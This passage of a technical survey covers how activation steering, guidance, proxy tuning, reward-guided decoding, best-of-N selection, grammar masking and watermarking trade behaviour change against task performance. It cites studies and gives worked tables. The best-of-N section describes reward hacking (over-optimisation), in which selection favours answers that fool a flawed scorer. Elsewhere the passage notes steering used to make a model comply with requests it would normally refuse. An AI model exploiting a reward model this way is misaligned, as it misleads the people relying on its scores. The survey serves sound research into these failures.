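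$$\text{budget}(\varepsilon) = g\sqrt{\varepsilon/k}$$

Doubling the steering strength doubles the effect but quadruples the loss, so halving the strength keeps half the effect and avoids three quarters of the loss. This applies only while the strength is small enough for the two approximations to hold.

### What a ceiling on accuracy can rule out

The next table applies both formulas to a model with $B_0 = -0.5$ and a question it answers correctly 80% of the time. It uses $\Delta\lambda = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, which lie within the ranges Wolf and colleagues fitted to real models. It shows the ceiling for the tightest possible value of $c$ and for $c = 0.45$, which is near the top of what their results support.

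| Strength $r$ | Floor on $B$ | Minimum share of wanted answers | Ceiling on accuracy, $c = 1$ | Ceiling on accuracy, $c = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 25% | 80% | 90% |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 80% | 69% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 98% | 49% | 68% |
| 10 | 1.00 | over 99% | 23% | 40% |

At $r = 2.5$ the looser ceiling is 83%, which is above the unsteered accuracy of 80%, so the theorem is consistent with either a three-point gain or a forty-point drop. At $r = 5$ the ceiling is 68%, so accuracy falls by at least 12 points.

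Suppose the deployer will accept a loss of three percentage points in accuracy. The looser upper bound falls below 77% at about $r = 3.6$, so every stronger setting exceeds that limit. Weaker settings may exceed it too, because accuracy can be well below the bound, so an upper bound alone cannot show that a setting is safe.

Steering is not certain to harm performance on a given question. The ceiling holds with probability $1 - 2/T$, where $T$ is the number of likely answers, which gives 80% for ten likely answers but only 50% on a four-option exam. For the remaining questions, the random shift happens to favour the correct answer over all the others or put it below them all. Averaged over a four-option exam, the bound on accuracy tends to 25%, the score from guessing, instead of zero.

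### Tests on Llama 2 13B

Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements. The chat version already did both, so they steered it the other way. They built each vector from 128 pairs of contrasting texts and measured behaviour on 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements. For both models and both behaviours, $r = 2.5$ was enough to turn $B$ from negative to positive.

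They then tested the same vectors on 100 MMLU questions each in international law, medical genetics and computer science, and recorded the probability the model gave to the correct letter. This probability peaked near $r = 0$ and fell roughly as a parabola on both sides. The chat model's score on HumanEval, a coding test with longer answers, varied with $r$ in the same way.

They estimated the parameters in two ways, by fitting the formulas to these curves and by measuring changes in the logits directly.

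| Parameter | Fitted to the curves | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, $\Delta\lambda$ | 0.5 to 3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Loss, $\kappa$ | 0.33 to 0.66 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

Fitting leaves the parameter free, so a good fit supports the shape of the curve but not its predicted steepness. The direct measurements test the steepness, and the two ranges for the gain don't overlap. The missing factor of one half widens the disagreement. Including that factor and using $\Delta\lambda = 0.2$ lowers the floor in the worked example at $r = 2.5$ from 0.60 to −0.29, which guarantees only 35% wanted answers. This doesn't refute the theorem, because real behaviour may exceed the floor, but the guarantee is too weak for choosing a setting.

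The test on harmful instructions is also indirect, because it doesn't show whether the probabilities for any single instruction follow a tanh. The models always gave their most likely answer, so each instruction should switch between compliance and refusal at one strength. The smooth curve comes from averaging 100 instructions that switch at different strengths.

According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic's 2024 study of social biases in Claude 3 Sonnet found similar trends. That study steered the model using features, which are directions that a separate network extracts from the model's activations. Later researchers have tried to explain what happens at larger steering strengths and to reduce the resulting loss in task performance.

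### Why the curves bend

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also reach a quadratic loss, but they start from a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and in which every concept is a separate group of words. They measure quality by cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. A lower value means better predictions.

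In this model, steering adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the logit of each word $z$. $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of that word after the positive examples used to build the vector, minus the average after the negative ones. For small α, cross-entropy rises by

$$\Delta\text{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\overline{\operatorname{Var}(M)}$$

where the bar is an average over contexts. The formula has no linear term because a perfectly trained model is at the lowest point of its loss curve, and a small step in any direction from there leads uphill. The variance shows where steering is expensive. If the plausible next words all have similar values of $M$, as they might in the middle of a calculation, a sycophancy vector barely changes their relative probabilities.

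The theory also predicts that words outside the target concept reach their highest probability at a lower steering strength than words that belong to it. At intermediate strengths, the words outside the concept are already becoming less likely, while the model can still choose among many concept words. At higher strengths, a few words hold most of the probability. The strengths at which the peaks occur depend on the context, so a single α will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

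To test the prediction about loss, Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In every model they tested, the loss curve was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths, where normalisation makes the output independent of the prompt.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's preference between answers separately from the quality of its output, which the paper calls utility. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to two matched answers to each prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. The ratio of the two probabilities measures preference, and their sum measures utility. Suppose the probabilities are 12% and 28%, and steering changes them to 21% and 9%. The preference has reversed, but utility has fallen from 40% to 30%. However, if steering made the model more likely to write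 a different review of equal quality, and less likely to write either of these two, the measure would count that as lost utility.

Their explanation is geometric. Training concentrates hidden states in a limited region, the activation manifold, and the later layers can reliably process only states close to it. A steering vector moves the state along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves the region. Xu and colleagues model the damage with a validity factor,

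$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $m$ is the steering strength, $m_0$ is the point at which the line meets the region, and $L$ and $p$ control how fast validity declines. The log-odds of the two measures are then

$$\text{preference} = (a\,m + b)\,D(m) + \text{constant}, \qquad \text{utility} = b'\,D(m) + \text{constant}$$

When $m$ is small, $D$ is close to 1 and the preference rises linearly with $m$. When $m$ is large, $D$ shrinks faster than $m$ grows, so the gain in preference can disappear along with the utility.

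These formulas explained over 95% of the variation in most tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. However, $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ take separate values for positive and negative strengths, so the utility curve has eight adjustable numbers and the preference curve nine, enough to fit most smooth curves. The fits also don't use any measured distance from the region, so they are weak evidence that leaving it causes the damage.

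### Where the theories disagree

| | Wolf and colleagues | Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted behaviour at high strength | Approaches certainty | Follows an S-curve | Can rise and then collapse |
| Performance at high strength | Accuracy falls to guessing | Cross-entropy levels off | Utility levels off |
| Can weak steering improve performance? | Not ruled out | Not on the training data | Yes, if $m_0$ is not zero |

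The evidence suggests that even strong steering does not guarantee the wanted response. The final normalisation limits the length of the hidden state, so its movement cannot stay proportional to $r$ at high strengths. This undermines Wolf and colleagues' corollary that a strong enough vector guarantees a wanted response to any adversarial prompt, because the corollary assumes proportionality at those strengths. The preference curves that Xu and colleagues measured flatten out instead of continuing to rise. Taimeskhanov's own experiments mostly produced the predicted S-curve.

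Normalisation and departure from the manifold could each explain the flattening. A test could compare two pushes that change the normalised hidden state equally, one that keeps it on the manifold and one that moves it off. If only the second lowered utility, that would support departure from the manifold as the explanation.

The parabolas on MMLU and the U-shaped curves on web text both support a loss that is quadratic in steering strength near zero. Whether weak steering can improve performance depends on the task. The proof that it can't help assumes the model is perfectly trained on the text used for the measurement, but a model may be far from its best on a particular exam. If so, the loss curve has a slope at zero, and weak steering in the direction that lowers the loss improves the score.

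Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to train better vectors. Their method, SPLIT, widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities while keeping both high. They tested it on AxBench, which combines a judge model's scores for the target concept, instruction following and fluency into one score from 0 to 2. Averaged-difference vectors scored 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen, and SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 on both. An earlier training method had already reached 1.56 on Gemma and 1.64 on Qwen, so most of the improvement comes from training the vector by either method.

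### Attention drawn away from relevant tokens

Wolf's second theorem does not specify a source for its random noise. *Don't Lose Focus* identifies one for query steering, a variant of activation steering that edits the attention blocks instead of the residual stream.

An attention block compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector for each available token. The scaled dot products are the scores, and softmax turns them into attention weights that add up to 100%. Adding $\alpha v$ to the query changes the score of token $j$ by

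$$\frac{\alpha\, v\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $k_j$ is the token's key and $d$ is the number of entries in it. If every score rose by the same amount, the weights would stay the same. Steering therefore affects attention only through differences between keys.

Suppose the price in a maths problem receives 80% of the attention. If steering lowers the price's attention score by 1 relative to everything else, its share drops to 60%. In one of the paper's examples, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that a problem did not give the cost of a pizza, although it did.

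Attention is normally concentrated on a few tokens. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of it. Query steering moved attention from these tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more. Blocking every change in attention would also block the intended effect, because the steering works through the same changes. Removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the effect on truthfulness.

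The paper's remedy, SKOP, removes only the part of the vector that takes attention away from focus tokens. It runs the unsteered model on a set of ordinary tasks and, in each attention head, subtracts the keys of other tokens from those of focus tokens. It then finds the directions in which these differences are largest. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the corrected vector is

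$$\tilde v = v - UU^{\top}v$$

SKOP makes this correction in the 20% of heads where the vector would disturb attention most and leaves the vector unchanged elsewhere. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Corrigibility is willingness to be corrected. The last four rows give scores on tests of other abilities, averaged over the steering tasks.

| Test | Unsteered | Query steering | With SKOP |
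|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility (1 to 4) | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

The behavioural scores with and without SKOP are almost equal, so the comparison is close to a matched-effect one. SKOP reduced the average loss on the other abilities from 33 points to 4. The losses are large partly because the study chose the steering strength that maximised each behaviour, regardless of the effect on the other tests. Even with SKOP, maths scores fell by almost nine points, which would still exceed a three-point limit.

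When the study separated the two parts of the vector, the part SKOP keeps produced most of the steering effect and the part it removes caused most of the performance loss. This is good evidence for the explanation, but only for query steering. An edit to the residual stream affects queries, keys, values and feed-forward blocks at once, and nobody has shown how much of the resulting performance loss comes from attention.

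Longer prompts made the problem worse. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B had to retrieve a fact from a long text while being steered to put its answers in quotation marks. With plain query steering, retrieval accuracy fell from 99.5% at 1,000 tokens of context to 72.6% at 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, the unsteered model scored 97.8%, and the model steered with SKOP scored 88.2%. The test covered only one model and one formatting task, but testing only short prompts would have missed the 25-point loss from plain steering.

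### Varying the strength with the input

Another way to reduce the cost is to steer only when the input calls for it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to each steered layer. The gate is a small classifier that reads the hidden state $h$ of each token and returns a number $g(h)$ between 0 and 1. The layer then blends the original state with its steered version $S(h)$:

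$$h' = (1-g(h))\,h + g(h)\,S(h)$$

DSAS works with any steering method that produces an $S(h)$. It scales the intervention on each token by a gate value, so a gate value of 0.05 applies 5% of the full intervention. The gates for reducing toxic language were trained on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones.

The comparison uses the lowest toxicity each method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value (about two points). The table shows toxicity scores, in percent, for averaged-difference vectors.

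| Model | Unsteered | Fixed strength | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

In effect, this measures how far a model can be steered before its task performance suffers. DSAS increased that limit from 11.8 to 16.9 points in the smaller Qwen model, from 15.2 to 19.6 in the larger one, and by only one point in Gemma, which had little toxicity left to remove.

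This improvement was measured mostly on an unsteered model, because MMLU questions and Wikipedia sentences are rarely toxic and the gate stays mostly closed. The tests don't show what happens when the gate opens on a legitimate task, such as summarising an abusive email. Gating would be even harder for sycophancy, because a gate that reacts to users stating opinions would open whether they are right or wrong, and the assistant lacks the skill to tell these cases apart.

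Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, adapt the strength by limiting how far the hidden state may move. They collect hidden states from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour. They then use the largest α that keeps the steered state within the distance covering 95% of those examples:

$$\alpha = \max\{\alpha : d(h+\alpha v) \le d_{0.95}\}$$

The distance $d$ is measured in standard deviations, so a state can move further in directions where the examples vary widely. Suppose that along a steering vector of length 1, the examples have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so the limit is about 6. A state at 1 can then move by about 5 before it reaches the limit, and a state at 5 by about 1. If no steering strength brings the state within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest.

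Vogels and colleagues tested this on free-form answers from six models, with three target behaviours. On their main measure, which is positive when steering corrects unwanted answers and negative when it spoils wanted ones, the method averaged 0.55, compared with 0.32 for a fixed multiplier of 1. The method's perplexity was slightly worse, at 4.7 against 4.3. They did not compare the two methods at equal effect or equal loss, or measure how steering for these behaviours affected reasoning or knowledge.

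Adapting the steering strength can also make results worse. The study included MERA, an earlier method that steers harder the further a state falls short of a threshold, which the researchers had calibrated on a spam-detection task. When they used MERA to make Llama-3.1-8B answer requests it would normally refuse, perplexity rose to 27.5, compared with 5.0 at the fixed multiplier, and none of the answers showed the target behaviour.

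### When steering raises a test score

Vogels and colleagues also used steering to try to raise accuracy directly. They built vectors from the MMLU questions each model answered correctly and those it got wrong, then steered towards the correct group. In the next table, 0.17 means that steering removed 17% of the errors, which would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 67%. A negative figure is the share of its original accuracy that the model lost.

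| Model | In-Distribution Steering | Fixed multiplier of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.49 | 0.07 |

Four models scored higher with In-Distribution Steering, so steering can improve measured capability. A steering vector cannot add facts that the weights lack, so the gains must come from answers the model could already produce but did not choose. Some gains may not reflect knowledge at all, because the test scores a single answer letter, and Gao and colleagues showed that steering vectors can favour a letter regardless of which answer it stands for.

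The manifold explanation does not easily account for the Qwen results. The method is designed to keep hidden states close to those that precede correct answers, yet Qwen2.5-7B lost almost half its accuracy with it, while the cruder fixed multiplier improved accuracy slightly. Although the steered states passed the method's distance check, they may have left the usual region in directions the check does not measure, because it keeps only 40% of the variation in the hidden states.

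An improvement on one test is also weak evidence about performance on others. In *Don't Lose Focus*, adding averaged-difference vectors to the residual stream raised Llama-3.1-8B's truthfulness score from 46 to 77. The same method cut the model's maths accuracy from 75% to an average of 14% across the vectors for all the target behaviours.

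## What decoding-time control costs

Decoding-time control acts on probabilities that the model has already computed, so it does not move hidden states into regions that later layers process badly. But a strong setting can select tokens, or whole answers, to which the model assigned very low probability, and these are often poor choices.

### Guidance weight

Classifier-free guidance began in image generation, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. At each step the model computes the next-token probabilities twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and combines them:

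$$\log \hat p(x) = \log p(x) + \gamma\,[\log p(x\mid c) - \log p(x)] + \text{constant}$$

The guidance weight γ is the steering strength. At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, γ = 1 is ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's influence. If the second run uses a default system prompt instead of no prompt, this becomes Dong and colleagues' method, with γ equal to their α plus one. Without the logarithms, the formula is

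$$\hat p(x) \propto p(x)\left(\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Suppose a system prompt asks for candid answers and a user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The reply can start with "Yes", "No" or "Candid". "Candid" is a poor start, and it becomes more likely only because the prompt contains the word. The probabilities at γ = 0 and γ = 1 are invented, and the rest are calculated with the formula.

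| Guidance weight γ | "Yes" | "No" | "Candid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 2 | 29% | 66% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| 4 | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| 5 | 1% | 36% | 63% |
| 8 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

Up to γ = 3, guidance makes the model more likely to correct the user. Above that, the model starts to produce "Candid" instead. The prompt made "No" 1.6 times as likely but "Candid" five times as likely, and each extra unit of γ applies these ratios again. At a high enough γ, the token with the largest ratio becomes the most likely, however unlikely it was under ordinary prompting. Sanchez and colleagues listed the tokens that guidance favoured most for the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", and forms of "dragon" came first at many steps.

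*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) limits this problem by blocking any token that is very unlikely under ordinary prompting. With "Candid" blocked, "No" has a 96% chance at γ = 5. The filter cannot remove a poor token that was already fairly likely.

Sanchez and colleagues tested several weights with CodeGen-350M, a small model for writing code, on the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval.

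| Guidance weight γ | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

Weak guidance slightly improved the single-attempt score but lowered the score for 100 attempts. Guidance concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which makes the attempts more alike. A deployer who combines guidance with best-of-N sampling therefore has less variety to select from.

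The same weight can also improve performance on one task and hurt performance on another. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on the factual questions in TriviaQA. The drop on TriviaQA alone would exceed a three-point capability limit.

Sanchez and colleagues asked people to compare guided and unguided answers from GPT4All, an early open assistant. At γ = 3, 75% of the votes favoured the guided answer for following the system prompt, and 52% favoured it for relevance to the user's question. Guided answers began to lose on relevance only from γ = 4. People didn't judge accuracy, so the study doesn't show that γ = 3 leaves other abilities intact.

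Newer evidence comes from masked diffusion language models, which fill in a blank text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Commitment Before Realization* (2026), a little guidance made the text more fluent than no guidance did, with perplexity lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5 on all seven subtasks. At a weight of 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times that minimum, and on most subtasks the model also met its target less often because it overshot.

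### Adding the difference between two small models

Expert mixing and proxy tuning also add a difference in logits, but take it from other models. In proxy tuning, a deployer trains a small model to show the wanted behaviour and compares it with the same small model before training. The difference then steers a large model whose weights stay fixed:

$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{trained}} - z_{\text{untrained}})$$

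Expert mixing can replace the untrained model with an "anti-expert" trained to show the opposite behaviour. Either way, the models need the same vocabulary, because the formula adds their logits token by token.

*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) shows that this formula multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities raised to the power α. As α grows, the large model's probabilities matter less, so the method can fail in the same way as guidance.

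*ProxyThinker* (2025) used small models trained for visual reasoning to steer Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which reads both text and images. On two visual maths tests, performance could improve noticeably over the unsteered model when α was between 0.1 and 1.0. As α neared 1.5, performance approached that of the small trained model, so the deployer was paying to run a 32-billion-parameter model for results closer to those of a 7-billion-parameter one.

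The paper plots the small model's score at α = ∞, but in that limit the formula picks the token with the largest *ratio* between the two small models' probabilities, which may be a token that both consider very unlikely. Stronger settings could therefore do worse than the small model alone. Both tests also measured the skill the small models were trained for. A deployer would need to add tests of abilities that the large model has and the small ones lack, since steering could damage these most.

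### Steering by reward

Reward-guided decoding uses a reward model, which scores each answer. If $p(y)$ is the probability of an answer $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward, the target distribution is

$$p^*(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here a *smaller* β means stronger steering. In the original Australia example, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 73% and "No" 27%. If "No" earns a reward of 1 and "Yes" a reward of 0, the probability of "No" rises to 50% at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.5 and 95% at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, the probability of the answer with the highest reward approaches 100%, even if the model would almost never have written it without steering.

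This distribution maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the unsteered model, so no other method can get a higher average reward at the same KL. But Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that sampling from it exactly would require adding up the rewards of every possible continuation at every token, so practical methods approximate it. Soft best-of-N, for example, generates N answers and picks one at random with weights $e^{r/\beta}$. A large β makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very small β reduces the method to ordinary best-of-N.

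### Best-of-N and over-optimisation

Best-of-N sampling never selects an answer that the model did not write, but with a large N it can consistently select answers that are normally rare. As explained earlier, it weights each answer by its reward quantile $u$ raised to the power N − 1. Scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, the weight is $Nu^{N-1}$, so

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

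The formula measures the KL divergence of the selected answers from the unsteered ones, the reverse of the direction used earlier. It is exact if no single answer has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is otherwise an upper bound. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, the KL divergence is zero at any N.

The bound on KL divergence grows slowly with N, but even a small N allows a large loss in task performance. At N = 4 the bound is 0.64 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality a task score could fall by up to 56 points. The actual change depends on which outputs the reward model scores highly.

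Suppose a reward model ranks a model's answers so that the bottom half are wrong, the next 45% are correct, and the top 5% are wrong but score highly because of their style. Picking the highest-scoring of N sampled answers gives a correct one with probability $0.95^N - 0.5^N$, which is the chance that none of the N are in the top 5% minus the chance that all of them are in the bottom half.

| N | KL bound (nats) | Average score percentile | Correct answers |
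|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 | 75% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94 | 44% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98 | 4% |

The reward keeps increasing, but accuracy rises and then falls sharply. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. A deployer who monitored only the reward would choose N = 64, the worst setting in the table.

The same pattern appears in practice. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems first rose and then fell as N increased. Accuracy kept improving with the paper's remedy, which applies pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of giving less credit to uncertain estimates.

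Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. If the top 0.1% of answers in the example were correct, accuracy would be 76% at N = 4, 10% at N = 64 and 63% at N = 1,000, so it would change direction twice. For best-of-N, true quality does change direction exactly once if it rises and then falls only once along the reward model's ranking, as in the table.

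Predicting the turning point requires a measure of true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its labels. Larger language models gained less from selection than smaller ones, but the gold score peaked at a similar KL, so using a more capable model did not protect against a flawed scorer.

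*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated this approach with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law accounts for both the KL and the amount of preference data used to train the reward model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It held for both best-of-N and reward-tilted distributions. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so a deployer should check the predicted peak against human ratings or a test with known answers.

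### How a grammar changes the probabilities

Software that reads a model's output often needs an exact format, such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program uses the rules of the format to find which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It masks every other token by setting its probability to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total $m$ so that they add up to 1.

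Masking has no strength setting, but how much it changes the model's distribution depends on $m$, the total probability the unsteered model gives to the allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive a KL of $\ln(1/m)$ at each step, again measured from the steered distribution to the unsteered one. If a model would start with an opening brace only 1% of the time, forcing it to do so for JSON adds 4.6 nats.

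Masking can also distort the choice among valid outputs, because it checks only whether a token can lead to a valid ending, not how likely that ending is. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes five random binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. These are equally likely without masking, so each should have a probability of 1/17 once the invalid strings are excluded. But both 0 and 1 are valid first digits, so masking leaves each with a probability of 1/2. After a 0, only 00000 is possible, so that string gets a probability of 1/2.

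However, masking does not make any valid string less likely. Each of the other 16 has a probability of 1/32 with or without the mask. This is below the ideal 1/17, which a deployer could achieve by generating without a mask and discarding invalid outputs. If the correct answer is one of those 16 strings, masking produces it 3% of the time and discarding produces it 6% of the time. So masking is worse than repeated unmasked attempts, but no worse than a single unmasked attempt that has to be valid.

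Repeated attempts can be slow. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small correction that estimates how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. This correction reduced the KL divergence from the ideal distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of what masking alone produced, and took at most 1.25 times as long. KL divergence doesn't measure how often the answers are correct.

### Does masking harm reasoning?

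Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions considerably reduced models' reasoning performance. In one test, models had to join the last letters of four names. With JSON mode on, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before it reasoned. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode often matched or beat ordinary text, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

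The newer GPT-4o mini can be restricted to an exact schema, a list of fields in a fixed order. With the schema enforced, its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K but rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on the last-letter task, compared with ordinary text.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the finding on behalf of .txt, which sells structured-output software. One of the JSON-mode prompts included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote a clearer prompt and ran Llama 3 8B with and without masking. On the last-letter task, accuracy was 77% with masking and 73% without, a difference of about six questions out of 150. The grammar also required exactly four capital letters, which gave the masked version information about the answer.

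Two larger studies from 2026 compared the same prompt with and without masking. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested maths, science and logic problems in four formats. Averaged over six open models, asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. The loss from masking alone would use up just over half of a three-point capability limit. For Qwen3-32B writing maths answers in JSON, the total loss was 6.8 points without masking and 12.7 with it.

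In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues agree that most of the loss comes from the prompt, but they find no further loss from masking. They prove that masking cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer after a given piece of reasoning, because it divides the probability of each valid answer by the value of $m$ at each step, which never exceeds 1. The same argument covers reasoning written inside the format. It assumes that the grammar allows the correct answer and that a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

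That second condition probably explains much of the disagreement over masking. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even when the format was broken, and without masking only 56% of outputs were valid. Masking raised this to 92% but lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%. If a deployer's software rejects invalid outputs, masking would probably have produced more usable correct answers. If the software can recover answers from broken formats, masking would have reduced accuracy by 1.6 points.

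The table gives some of Nguyen and colleagues' results on the last-letter task, in percent, under strict scoring. In the first two columns of results, the model reasoned inside a JSON field. In the other three, it reasoned in ordinary text and then wrote a short JSON answer.

| Model | Inside JSON, no mask | Inside JSON, format mask | Text first, no mask | Text first, format mask | Text first, four letters required |
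|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 1.8 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 35.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

Some of the scores in the first column are very low because the scoring rejected valid JSON wrapped in code-block markers, which most software could remove. When the models reasoned in text first, the format mask changed almost nothing, and nearly all of the gain came from requiring four letters. So these results support the claim that masking a short final answer is harmless, but they don't show that enforcing a format improves reasoning.

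Reddy and colleagues report the largest benefit from separating the two steps. When a model with one billion parameters wrote an unmasked draft before its masked answer, its GSM8K score rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. They attribute the gain to the draft making the required format more likely, which reduces the distortion from masking. But a draft also lets the model work out the answer before giving it. In one of their examples, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format with only an answer field. With masking alone it answered 27, the result of dividing 81 by 3, and with a draft it answered 14, which is correct. A fairer test of their explanation would compare masked and unmasked answers after the same draft.

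Masking can also fail badly with particular models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points on maths when Lee and colleagues asked for XML, another structured format, but 59.4 points when they enforced it. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% under the same conditions. Nguyen and colleagues' argument implies that either few of GPT-5.4 nano's correct unmasked answers were valid XML, or OpenAI's service does something more than masking. Either way, a deployer has to test the exact model and format together.

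The proof also requires the grammar to allow the correct answer, a condition that fails when a deployer uses masking to ban words. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then blocked those two words and allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy was 5.6 to 9.2 points lower than without the mask. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that the benefit depends on how well the grammar matches the programs the deployer wants. When the match was good, a model with two billion parameters gained more than one with 32 billion.

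The safest way to enforce a format is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask only to the final answer. Lee and colleagues had models answer in ordinary text and then rewrite the answer in the required format. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two, but the second pass roughly doubled the number of tokens.

### Watermark strength

Text watermarking is a useful example of how to report a steering strength. In a common design, the software uses a secret rule to put some of the vocabulary on a "green list" at each step and adds δ to the logits of those tokens. A detector that knows the rule counts the green tokens. If green tokens start with half of the probability, δ = 2 raises their share to 88%. But a token outside the list that starts with a probability of 99% still has 93% afterwards. A passage with only one sensible wording is therefore hard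 to watermark, and *MorphMark* (2025) finds that raising δ does not always help when green tokens start with little probability.

For watermarking, the behavioural effect is the detection rate, which researchers routinely report together with text quality. *DERMARK* (2025) reports that perplexity for OPT-1.3B, a small open model, rose from 215 without a watermark to 236 at δ = 1.0 and 247 at δ = 1.2. For GPT-2, perplexity was around 42,000 at every setting, including δ = 0. Text that unpredictable has little quality to lose, so the GPT-2 result is almost no help in judging how much the watermark reduces quality.

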